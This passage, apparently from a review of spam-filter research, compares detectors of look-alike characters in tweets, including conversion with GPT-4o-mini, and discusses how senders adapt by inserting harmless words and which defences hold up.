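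Cooper and colleagues trained the four detectors on part of their 700 tweets and tested them on the rest. F1 was between 0.70 and 0.88 with the tweets as posted, and 0.92 or 0.93 when GPT-4o-mini converted them first. The look-alikes account for this difference, but much of the improvement over the untrained detectors comes from learning how the annotators labelled this particular set.

### Senders who adapt

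A fixed table of look-alikes needs regular updates. In the tweets Cooper and colleagues collected, new look-alikes appeared every year from 2009 to 2022, and the Unicode Consortium's own list changes between versions. A retrained classifier also goes out of date, because it learns the edits that were common when its training data was collected.

Once a filter handles look-alikes well, senders also have more reason to insert harmless words, and none of the conversion methods or character-level models defends against that. Adversarial training can, if the training data includes inserted words. The networks without negative weights described earlier ignore added words, but they depend entirely on recognising the spam words. Placing a look-alike converter in front of such a network would protect those words, but none of these studies tested the combination, and it would not reduce the network's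 errors on ordinary mail.
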